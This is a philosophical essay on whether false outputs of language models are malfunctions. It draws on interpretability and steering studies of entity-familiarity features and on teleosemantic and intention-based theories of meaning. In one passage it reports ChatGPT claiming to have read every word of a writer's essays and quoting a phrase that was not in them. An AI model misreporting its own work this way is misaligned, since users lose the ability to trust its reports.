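A greeting-card company might advertise a chatbot that supplies anyone's birthday, but build it on a model that has no search tool and has never encountered most people's birthdays. Supplying birthdays is the chatbot's deployment function because the company deploys it for that purpose, but the chatbot could never have performed that function.

Philosophers disagree about whether objects of this kind malfunction. *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* (2019) gives the example of feng shui mirrors, which seem to be for deflecting qi energy. This is a phantom function, one that no object of the type can perform. Toyoshima and Jansen report that the philosopher Roberts regards phantom functions as severe cases of malfunction. Baker holds instead that an amulet or a perpetual motion machine fails without malfunctioning,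 because its intended function is physically impossible.

Toyoshima and Jansen suggest that an amulet may have only a "placebo capacity" rather than the function of driving off evil spirits. A placebo capacity is the capacity to satisfy the owner's desire subjectively because the owner believes that the amulet works. The birthday chatbot has this capacity too. A customer who receives "3 July" can be satisfied with the answer until the friend says that the card came months early.

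Supplying birthdays, unlike perpetual motion, is physically possible, since a clerk with a register of births can do it. Baker's exception therefore doesn't cover the chatbot. "Physically possible" can't mean possible for that particular object, because then a kettle with a burnt-out element could never malfunction. Baker also counts bad designs and badly chosen materials, such as soft metal in a key, as sources of malfunction. If the card company had built the model to supply birthdays, the wrong dates would be malfunctions under Baker's definition, but Floridi and colleagues would call them design errors.

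The model is harder to fault if the company took a general-purpose chatbot and gave it the job. If someone uses a mainframe as an anchor and the boat drifts away because the mainframe is too light, the owner chose the wrong anchor, but the mainframe has not malfunctioned. Bahr's standard gives the same result, because a model that never contained the birthdays has not lost an ability that a repair could restore. When the model gives wrong dates, it fails at the function the company gave it, but it is unsuitable for that function rather than defective.

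The company could solve the problem by connecting the model to a register of births. If that connection later broke and the birthday service gave wrong dates again, the service would have malfunctioned, although the model would be working as before.

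## Whether a part can malfunction while the whole does what it was trained to do

When the birthday service loses its connection to the register, the service malfunctions but its language model works as before. Similarly, part of a model can malfunction while the whole model does what it was trained to do. A poker program is supposed to bluff, so a misleading bet is not a failure. But some part of the program has to keep track of its cards, and that part has a truth-directed function even though the whole program does not. If it records a king as a queen, it has failed, whatever the program then bets.

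Likewise, a language model whose only function is to produce plausible text might contain parts whose function is to register which facts the model can recall. If one of those parts malfunctioned, the model could produce a false but plausible output. The argument that nothing has malfunctioned does not rule this out, because its second premise concerns only the function of the whole model.

### Features that respond to familiar names

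A model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and calculates its output from them. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning because it is used in many unrelated calculations. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity that appear with one recognizable kind of content, such as mentions of Texas. They can find these with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time.

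Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this tool to Google's Gemma 2 models. They first tested what the models could recall about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched for features that were active for only one group. One feature responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, and to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

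The researchers also changed the strength of these features while the model ran, a method called steering. Strengthening the unknown-item feature made the smaller Gemma 2 chat model decline almost every question about unknown items, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-item feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, although its overall rate of declining fell only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

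Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before it was trained to decline questions. Fine-tuning apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in a companion paper, uses a replacement model that imitates the original but has 30 million features in place of some of its parts. For a given prompt, the researchers graph how these features affect one another and the output. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by strengthening or weakening the same features there.

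When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. When given only the phrase "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball". That is a reasonable guess for a text predictor, since the name of a sport usually follows that phrase.

A group of "can't answer" features pushed Haiku toward declining to answer. Features that respond to almost any exchange between a user and an assistant switch this group on, so declining seems to be the default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

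The researchers could produce either kind of error by changing the strength of the "known answer" features. Strengthening them in the question about Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Haiku also gave a false answer without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, while none were active for Batson. When the researchers strongly suppressed the active features in the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and Haiku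 eventually declined.

This is good evidence that features for familiar names contributed to the false answer about Karpathy, but the account is incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' ordinary activity. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, whereas the equivalent change had worked in Gemma 2. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their examples come from that quarter. The study therefore cannot show what share of Haiku's false answers arises this way.

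Later work found internal signals of name familiarity in more models, but not all of these models tended to decline to answer when a name was unfamiliar. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, studied twelve models from four families, using 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. A simple classifier was applied to each model's activations just before the model began to answer. Given one real and one invented name, it scored the real one as more familiar 86 to 93 percent of the time in the largest model of each family. A classifier given only the spelling reached 79 percent, so part of the signal may reflect spelling.

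Of those four large models, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined to answer. The other three, Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B, gave 1,600 answers each.

Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B using the difference between its average activations for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Pushing the activations toward "unfamiliar" raised the share of well-known athletes the model declined to describe from 24 to 100 percent. Pushing them toward "familiar" lowered the share for obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Random changes of the same size ruined the text. The experiment used only 42 athletes in each group and altered the activations throughout the answer, not just before it. It therefore shows that a change in familiarity can control whether the model declines, but not that the model's own familiarity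 signal normally does so.

### What the signal is for

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes false answers like the one about Karpathy as a "misfire" of the "known answer" circuit. That word implies that the circuit was supposed to do something else. The features' names can't establish this, because researchers chose them after looking at texts that activated the features.

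Karpathy is well known, so the features fired correctly if their function is to respond to familiar names, but incorrectly if it is to register that the model can recall the answer. Familiarity and recall usually go together, because a name that appears often in the training text tends to come with facts. But as Brzezinka points out, a model can register that someone exists without having any usable facts about them. The same problem arises in deciding whether the frog's response is for small dark specks or for flies.

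An etiological account can consider two stages of training separately. During pretraining, a feature for familiar names might have survived because it helped the model use any facts it had stored. Fine-tuning then rewarded the model for answering some questions and declining others. If fine-tuning strengthened the connection from familiar names to the "can't answer" features because this separated the two kinds of question, the connection's function is to let the model answer only when it can. In the Karpathy case, the connection failed to do this, though the feature may have done what pretraining selected it for. Similarly, feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of their descendants flew, and a feather that is poor for flight can still keep an animal warm.

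This history is plausible, but the experiments examined finished models, not how training formed the connection. The connection might be a side effect of some other change that lowered the loss.

On Cummins's causal-role account, the features' function depends on what one is trying to explain. Their role is to lift the default when the model has an answer, if one is explaining how Haiku answers questions about Michael Jordan, or when it has none, if one is explaining how Haiku invents papers. Both explanations are correct, and an engineer could use either to decide what to change, but neither makes the invented paper a failure.

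The features could still get their function from people's intentions. Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) argues that the parts of opaque networks have no functions of this kind, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. Haiku is evidence for the point about beliefs, since its engineers did not write the "can't answer" features and Anthropic describes the discovery that the model declines by default as counterintuitive.

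*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies that people can give a part a function without knowing that the part exists. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, and the minerals helped it last by forming them. The paper concludes that forming these structures was the minerals' function. In general, if people use a system to do G, and a part contributes to G by doing F, doing F is the part's *component-level deployment function*.

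The reply is convincing, partly because discovering what a part does should not give it a function. If a part's function depended on its makers' beliefs, the "can't answer" features would have had no function until researchers noticed them, and might have acquired one that day.

If the definition required a part to contribute on every occasion, a part that failed would lose its function at that moment, as a diseased heart does on Cummins's account. The paper avoids this by referring to a part's "characteristic" contribution, which presumably means the contribution it usually makes. Haiku's "known" features usually help it answer questions about famous people, so they can fail in the case of Karpathy.

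Qwen3-14B's activations also distinguish real names from invented ones, but this model never declined, so the signal has no characteristic role in preventing invented biographies. Similarly, if a smoke detector senses smoke but was never wired to an alarm, the fault is in how the system was put together, not in the detector.

Haiku's circuit can count as having failed under both etiological and deployment accounts when it let the model name the wrong paper. The accounts differ on the circuit in a copy of Haiku that a publisher uses only to invent biographies for fictional characters, as they do on the quiz company's model.

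### False alarm or defect

Few people would call a smoke detector broken because it sounds when someone burns toast. Sensitive detectors give some false alarms even when they work properly, and a language model's signal for familiar names may do the same.

Suppose the strength of the signal averages 2 for questions the model can answer and 0 for those it can't, and varies around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If any strength above 1 overrides the model's default of declining, the model will attempt 84 percent of the questions it can answer and 16 percent of those it can't. Raising the cutoff to 2 reduces the second figure to about 2 percent, but the model then declines half the questions it can answer, and no cutoff eliminates both errors.

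The best cutoff depends on the scoring rule and is much higher under Kalai and colleagues' 9-point penalty for a wrong answer than under a rule with no penalty.

Even an accurate signal of familiarity is also an imperfect guide to knowledge. Brzezinka had another language model grade Bielik-11B's answers. They were right 6 percent of the time for the tenth of names with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and 68 percent of the time for the tenth with the most. A detector that perfectly identified the most popular names would therefore still let through many false answers.

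The possible causes of failure for a heart or a sperm cell apply to the familiarity signal too:

- The signal succeeds when it lifts the default for Michael Jordan the basketball player.
- It has bad luck when a name the model has no facts about happens to produce a signal just above the cutoff.
- It meets unsuitable conditions when a user asks about a plumber who is also called Michael Jordan. In the training text, that name almost always came with facts about someone famous.
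- It is defective if, say, a corrupted file makes it fire for every name that begins with K.

The false answer about Karpathy looks more like an ordinary false alarm than a defect. The "known" features were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan, as one would expect from a working detector that responds more weakly to a name associated with only some facts. But this weak signal was enough to override the default, so the cutoff might be too low. Several kinds of evidence could settle whether it is, but one example can't.

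Researchers could first measure which questions the model can answer, then record the signal for thousands of them. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names this way, but the Karpathy case requires sorting individual questions, since a model may know someone's profession but none of their papers. If most false alarms came from borderline cases, they would be consistent with a detector that works properly. If the features often fired strongly for people the model knows nothing about, like Batkin, ordinary overlap would not explain it.

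Researchers could also move the circuit's cutoff slightly and score the model by the rule its trainers used. If a small change removed many false answers without losing correct ones, training left the circuit badly adjusted. If every change that reduced false answers also removed so many correct ones that the score fell, the circuit would be doing its job about as well as its signal allows. Existing steering experiments are too coarse to test this because they push models toward declining everything or nothing.

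A third test would repeat the training from different random starting weights. If most of the new models had far fewer false alarms, this one would be defective by comparison with others of its kind. If they all had about the same number, the cause would be a limitation of the design or the training text.

Even a familiarity signal that works properly may not be the best information a model has. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature associated with uncertainty. Among questions the model answered rather than declined, this feature was more active for a wrong answer than for a right one about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The model therefore carried some information about which of its answers would be wrong, but still gave them. If training never connected that feature to declining, nothing has broken, though engineers could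 try to improve the model by adding the connection.

How a model uses its familiarity signal can also depend on the subject. Gemma-4-12B declined to answer 52 to 64 percent of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 percent of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes the difference to a policy of caution about biographies. So when the model invents a fact about an obscure town, the familiarity signal may be correct, and the model may lack the same caution about towns.

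A part of a model can malfunction without making the whole model fail. Suppose a damaged feature marks an obscure footballer as familiar, and the model, which has no facts about him, guesses that he plays football. The answer is true and the user is satisfied, even though the feature malfunctioned. If the trainers never penalized wrong answers, the training would also have favored a false guess, such as tennis.

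## Whether an output can be false when nothing has the job of making it true

If a model guesses that an obscure footballer plays tennis, we call the guess false because we take the words to be about him. That assumption is less secure under teleosemantics, which explains what a state or sign represents by its function. If nothing had a function concerned with truth, a model's text might represent nothing, in which case it could not be false.

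### How a function can explain falsehood

The vervet monkeys of Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call, and look down at the snake call. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) uses these calls to explain the theory. Looking up helps a monkey survive if there is an eagle overhead, so the call that triggers this response represents an eagle. Its meaning depends on how the listeners respond, not on what prompts the caller. Even if the callers often mistook clouds and airplanes for eagles, the call would still mean "eagle".

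More generally, suppose something responds to a sign *R* with behavior *B*, and the purpose of the response is to achieve *E*. Then *R* represents *C*, the condition that ensures *B* leads to *E*, and whatever produces *R* has the function of producing it when *C* holds. *R* is true if *C* holds and false if it doesn't. For the eagle call, *B* is looking up, *E* is avoiding capture, and *C* is the presence of an eagle.

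A call prompted by a cloud is therefore false. Papineau imagines that the monkeys call at the slightest hint of an eagle, because looking up unnecessarily does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal. Most eagle calls would then be false, but producing false alarms would still not be part of the call's function, since no monkey benefits from looking up at a cloud.

Some false beliefs seem to be useful because they are false. Most psychologically healthy people are said to overrate their social standing, and Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that this makes them more enterprising. He replies that such a belief has two functions, to raise self-esteem and to guide people toward what they want. The second function gives the belief its content, and the belief needs to be true to serve it. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the $100 prize because they overrate their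 status probably won't win.

This reply affects the comparison between language models and Plantinga's seriously ill patient, whose false optimism about surviving served its function. If Papineau is right, the patient's belief is about the odds of survival only because it also belongs to a system that guides action by the facts. Without that system, the patient would have a comforting feeling but not a false belief. A language model whose only function was to produce plausible text would have no such system to give its outputs content.

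### A dilemma for the argument

The argument that nothing has malfunctioned relies on the premises that a language model's function is to produce plausible text and that a false output can be plausible. Teleosemantics seems to leave anyone who accepts both premises with two unwelcome options:

- If something connected with the output has a truth-directed function, the output can be false, but then something has failed at its function.
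- If nothing connected with the output has such a function, the output is not false, and the argument's conclusion about false outputs is about nothing.

The second option is a serious one. Suppose a branch creaks in the wind and sounds exactly like the eagle call. The monkeys look up and see no eagle, but the branch has not given a false alarm, because it never had the job of creaking when eagles were near. Mann and Pain (2021) explain in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* that, on Millikan's version of the theory, a signal has content only if its sender and receiver are adapted to each other. Honeybees that dance to show where food is, for example, are adapted to the bees that watch them. A pure text predictor seems closer to the branch than to the honeybees.

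Post-training may give some models the function of producing true outputs, but training on prediction alone probably doesn't. Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* describes a hypothetical model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model could become very good at predicting this language, so predicting well does not require any connection with the world. Its outputs could be bad predictions but never false. A model's outputs in English can be false because people were using English words to talk about the world long before any model produced them.

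### Functions that belong to the words

Millikan holds that words and grammatical forms have functions of their own, which she calls stabilizing functions. People keep using a form because speakers and hearers both benefit from the usual response to it. Declarative sentences, for instance, stay in use because they give hearers true beliefs often enough to be worth using and heeding. On this view, a word gets its meaning from the history of earlier uses from which it was copied, whatever its user is thinking.

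Grindrod argues that language models can continue this line. Their training text is a record of people using words for various purposes, and a model produces a word partly because of how people have used it. By contrast, if an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell "Nero played while Rome burned", the history of those words does not help explain the trail.

Grindrod also uses Gareth Evans's account of names to explain how a model could refer to someone it has never encountered. On this account, producers know the bearer of a name directly and can add to what the community knows about him. Consumers use the name by drawing on that shared information, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Adam Kalai's colleagues are producers of his name. DeepSeek-V3 is at most a consumer, but a consumer can still use the name to say something false about him.

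"Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July" uses existing words and grammar, even if the sentence itself is new. Papineau points out that a bee's dance can likewise indicate a place that no earlier dance has indicated.

If the truth-directed function belongs to the words, a defender can accept the first option in the dilemma with little damage to the argument. The sentence failed to give its reader a true belief, but that failure need not be the model's, just as a printing press does not fail at printing when it prints a false sentence. The words are not defective either, since "3 July" is a good name for a date. The dispute therefore returns to whether producing plausible text is the model's only function.

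Grindrod's account may be too demanding in one respect. He suggests that the functions of words help explain the output of language models but not that of a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it. But a bigram model's statistics also come from people's use of words. If a bigram model printed "Paris is in Spain", most readers would call the sentence false. So words may keep their meanings even in the output of very simple programs, which makes this way out of the dilemma easier.

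### Whether words need someone who means them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an utterance has a literal meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", they think her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "There is something in the boot" may be about footwear in Canada and a car in Britain.

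They extend the point to every expression. The same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so the speaker's intentions have to connect them with the conventions of one. These intentions can consist in the way a speaker's thoughts lead to her words, and need not be conscious. But a language model, on their account, has learned only how tokens go together, so it has no thoughts about bats or birthdays to express.

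If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, DeepSeek-V3's three dates were not strictly false. The dispute about malfunction remains, though, because they describe hallucinations as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation", and we can still ask whether the model was supposed to produce text that is true on that interpretation. They also accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs. A company could therefore deploy a model to help readers learn the right dates, and "3 July" would defeat that purpose even if it meant nothing.

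One of their reasons for denying that models have the right intentions is weak. They point out that a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or cricket, but this is true only of the first step. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the model then recalculates those numbers using the surrounding words, and there is strong evidence that the results differ for different senses of a word.

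Stone and Stojnić also agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but deny that meaning requires them, even in people. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but a slip of the tongue produces "Rats belong to the family felidae." The sentence is meaningful but false, and would lose the speaker a point in a trivia contest, although the speaker never intended to use the word "rats". On their account, which words a person has used depends on which items the brain's language system selects, and what those words mean depends on their history in the community.

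This account can also explain the bat example. If Sita's language system selected the word for the animal, her sentence is about an animal, even if all her listeners think of cricket. When a speaker makes a slip, the selected word differs from the intended one, and the selected word seems to determine what she has said. The two words are usually the same, so it is easy to think that the intention determines what is said.

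A defender of intentions could answer that a person who says "rats" by mistake is still trying to speak English. Slips show that a word can mean something the speaker did not intend on that occasion, but not that words could have meaning without any intentions. The same answer applies to an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye take from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so she has said something false about Peano, though she knows nothing else about him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model could refer to Peano in the same way, by picking up the name from people who use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy at least intends to use the name as others do.

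Stone and Stojnić's comparison with chess is more persuasive. A chess program does not intend to follow the rules, but its outputs are still chess moves because its programmers built it to calculate them. Some of those moves are blunders. Similarly, a chatbot's outputs can be English sentences because its developers built it to produce English. This argument does rely on a function, but the function is to follow the conventions of a language, not to state truths. A model could have that function, lack any truth-directed one, and still produce false sentences.

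People treat chatbot text as meaningful when they complain about it. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied that it had read every word, and quoted a phrase that was not in the essay. Stone and Stojnić argue that calling such quotations fabricated presupposes that ChatGPT's text makes a claim about what Guinzburg wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the complaint requires only that the text have a natural interpretation, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement. Both sides can still accept that something was wrong with the reply.

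### Falsehood inside a game

Another possibility is that chatbot text is meaningful only within a game of make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that the outputs are literally meaningless but denies that people who learn from them must be confused. If an actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience imagines a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Mallory thinks chatbot text is a prop like the banana. Users imagine a character speaking to them, and the text guides what they imagine it saying.

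Make-believe can involve real people and places. *A Tale of Two Cities* is about the actual Paris, not an imaginary city of the same name. In the same way, users can imagine that DeepSeek's character is making a claim about the actual Adam Kalai, and compare that claim with his birthday.

People also use make-believe to learn about the world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener pretends that Italy is a boot and learns where to find Crotone on a map. Placing Crotone on the toe would defeat the purpose of this game. A false birthday likewise defeats the purpose of a game that people play to learn birthdays, though it might suit a murder mystery. On Mallory's view, then, an output can fail at a function concerned with truth because of what the game is for, even though the text has no literal meaning.

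Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory suggests that she was imagining a listener without believing in one. This explanation is kinder and probably better, but it is less convincing for someone who asks a chatbot when the next train leaves. That person may read the answer as they would read a departure board, without believing in a speaker or imagining one.

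The accounts of Grindrod and of Stone and Stojnić therefore fit ordinary use better, because on them the sentence can be false without any pretense. But on all four accounts, "3 July" can be wrong in a way that matters to someone buying a birthday card, even if the model has no truth-directed function. The argument that nothing has malfunctioned survives the dilemma, though anyone who makes it has to find the source of falsity outside the model, in the words or in what people do with them.

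### Error without a defect

A straight stick standing in water looks bent because light changes direction as it passes from water into air. The viewer's eyes and brain may be healthy and still represent the stick as bent, so misrepresentation is not the same as malfunction.

On Papineau's theory, a false representation fails to perform its own function, but the reason can be unsuitable conditions. For example, the visual system evolved mainly for looking at things through air, so it may fail when we look through something else. Papineau criticizes Neander for assuming that unhelpful surroundings alone cannot make a healthy animal's trait malfunction, since this would imply that a healthy frog does not misrepresent anything when it snaps at a speck of mud. He uses "malfunction" broadly, to include failures that don't require a defect. If we reserve the word for defects, we can say that the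 frog's signal is false but the frog has not malfunctioned.

The philosopher Tyler Burge separates accuracy from biological function more sharply. In a 2010 passage that Mann and Pain quote, he holds that biological explanations of function and psychological explanations that center on accuracy are different types of explanation. A perception can then be inaccurate but still succeed biologically. Papineau treats this as an objection to teleosemantics. He would reply that the jumpy monkeys benefit from being quick to call, but that each false alarm still fails to do what eagle calls are for.

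Neither philosopher's view lets us infer a defect from a falsehood. They differ over whether a falsehood must be a functional failure of any kind. If Burge's distinction also holds for text, a sentence can be inaccurate even if nothing had the function of making it accurate, and the dilemma does not arise.

Burnt toast can likewise set off a smoke detector that has no defect. Some philosophers doubt that a signal like this can strictly be false. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that teleosemantics explains how a state can track something, but not how it can represent things as being a certain way. Mann and Pain reply that a signal can misrepresent if it is supposed to correspond to some condition and doesn't. If Hutto and Myin are right, the "known answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could fire at the wrong time without being false. The sentence that named the wrong paper by Karpathy could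 still be false because of what its words mean.

A false output can occur without any malfunction. Suppose a model learned the name of a town's mayor from accurate text, and the mayor resigned this morning. When a user asks this afternoon who the mayor is, the model names the former mayor. The sources were right when people wrote them, the training went as planned, the weights are intact, and the user reads the answer correctly. The answer is false because the mayor resigned after the model was trained.

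DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai are harder to excuse this way. The model could have declined to give a date, but nobody can stop a stick in water from looking bent.

### A model without propositions

A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that language models represent the meanings of tokens, while truth belongs to whole propositions, so truth cannot control what the models generate. The paper calls this the "truth representation problem" and traces false outputs to it.

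The paper distinguishes this from the "truth source problem", which is that a model has no reliable supply of truths to learn from. For example, it cites a finding that large text collections made before 2020 contained far more statements that Pluto is the ninth planet than that it is a dwarf planet. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a model trained only on true sentences could still recombine their parts into a false one, and representing propositions perfectly would not prevent a model from learning false ones.

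The paper uses "represented proposition" to mean a separate unit that has a truth value, that engineers can find and change by itself, and that is tied to the facts or to a reliable record of them. Its best evidence that models lack such units comes from attempts to correct models' answers. Nicola De Cao and colleagues changed a model's answer about the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek". The model then became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. Correcting one row in an ordinary table of capitals would not affect the others.

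However, the paper concedes that models represent basic propositions, though each one is spread across a vast number of vectors rather than stored separately. This weakens the diagnosis, because human memories also seem to be spread across many brain cells, and people can still have true or false beliefs.

The paper proposes a remedy it describes as speculative, which is to explore models in which each basic proposition has something close to its own independent direction in vector space. This might make facts easier to correct, but it would not supply a birthday that is missing from the training text. The paper calls a proper representation of truth necessary but not sufficient for avoiding hallucinations, yet a great many of them may be avoidable without it. According to the paper, no commercial model stored facts this way as of late 2025. By then, gpt-5-thinking-mini was already giving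 far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

If models lack something they need for stating truths, the lack could be a defect, or it could be like a stone's inability to see, which nobody calls blindness because stones aren't supposed to see. *Language Without Propositions* calls the lack of properly represented propositions a structural flaw in the models' design. But it also accepts that the models' primary goal is to predict tokens, not to be accurate. Judged by that goal alone, the lack is not a flaw.

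The lack of anything with the job of making outputs true becomes a design flaw when someone builds or deploys a model to state facts. According to the paper, a tendency to make things up can be useful in fiction, so whether the lack is a flaw depends on the model's purpose. Even in a model meant for facts, it would not be a malfunction of that one model, because every model of the same design has it. It would be more like the flaw in an early zipper design that never stayed closed.

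The mistake about Russia would be different. If correcting Namibia's capital made a model start giving the wrong capital for Russia, engineers could compare it with the unedited version, which gave the right one. That comparison would be good evidence that their repair had caused a malfunction.
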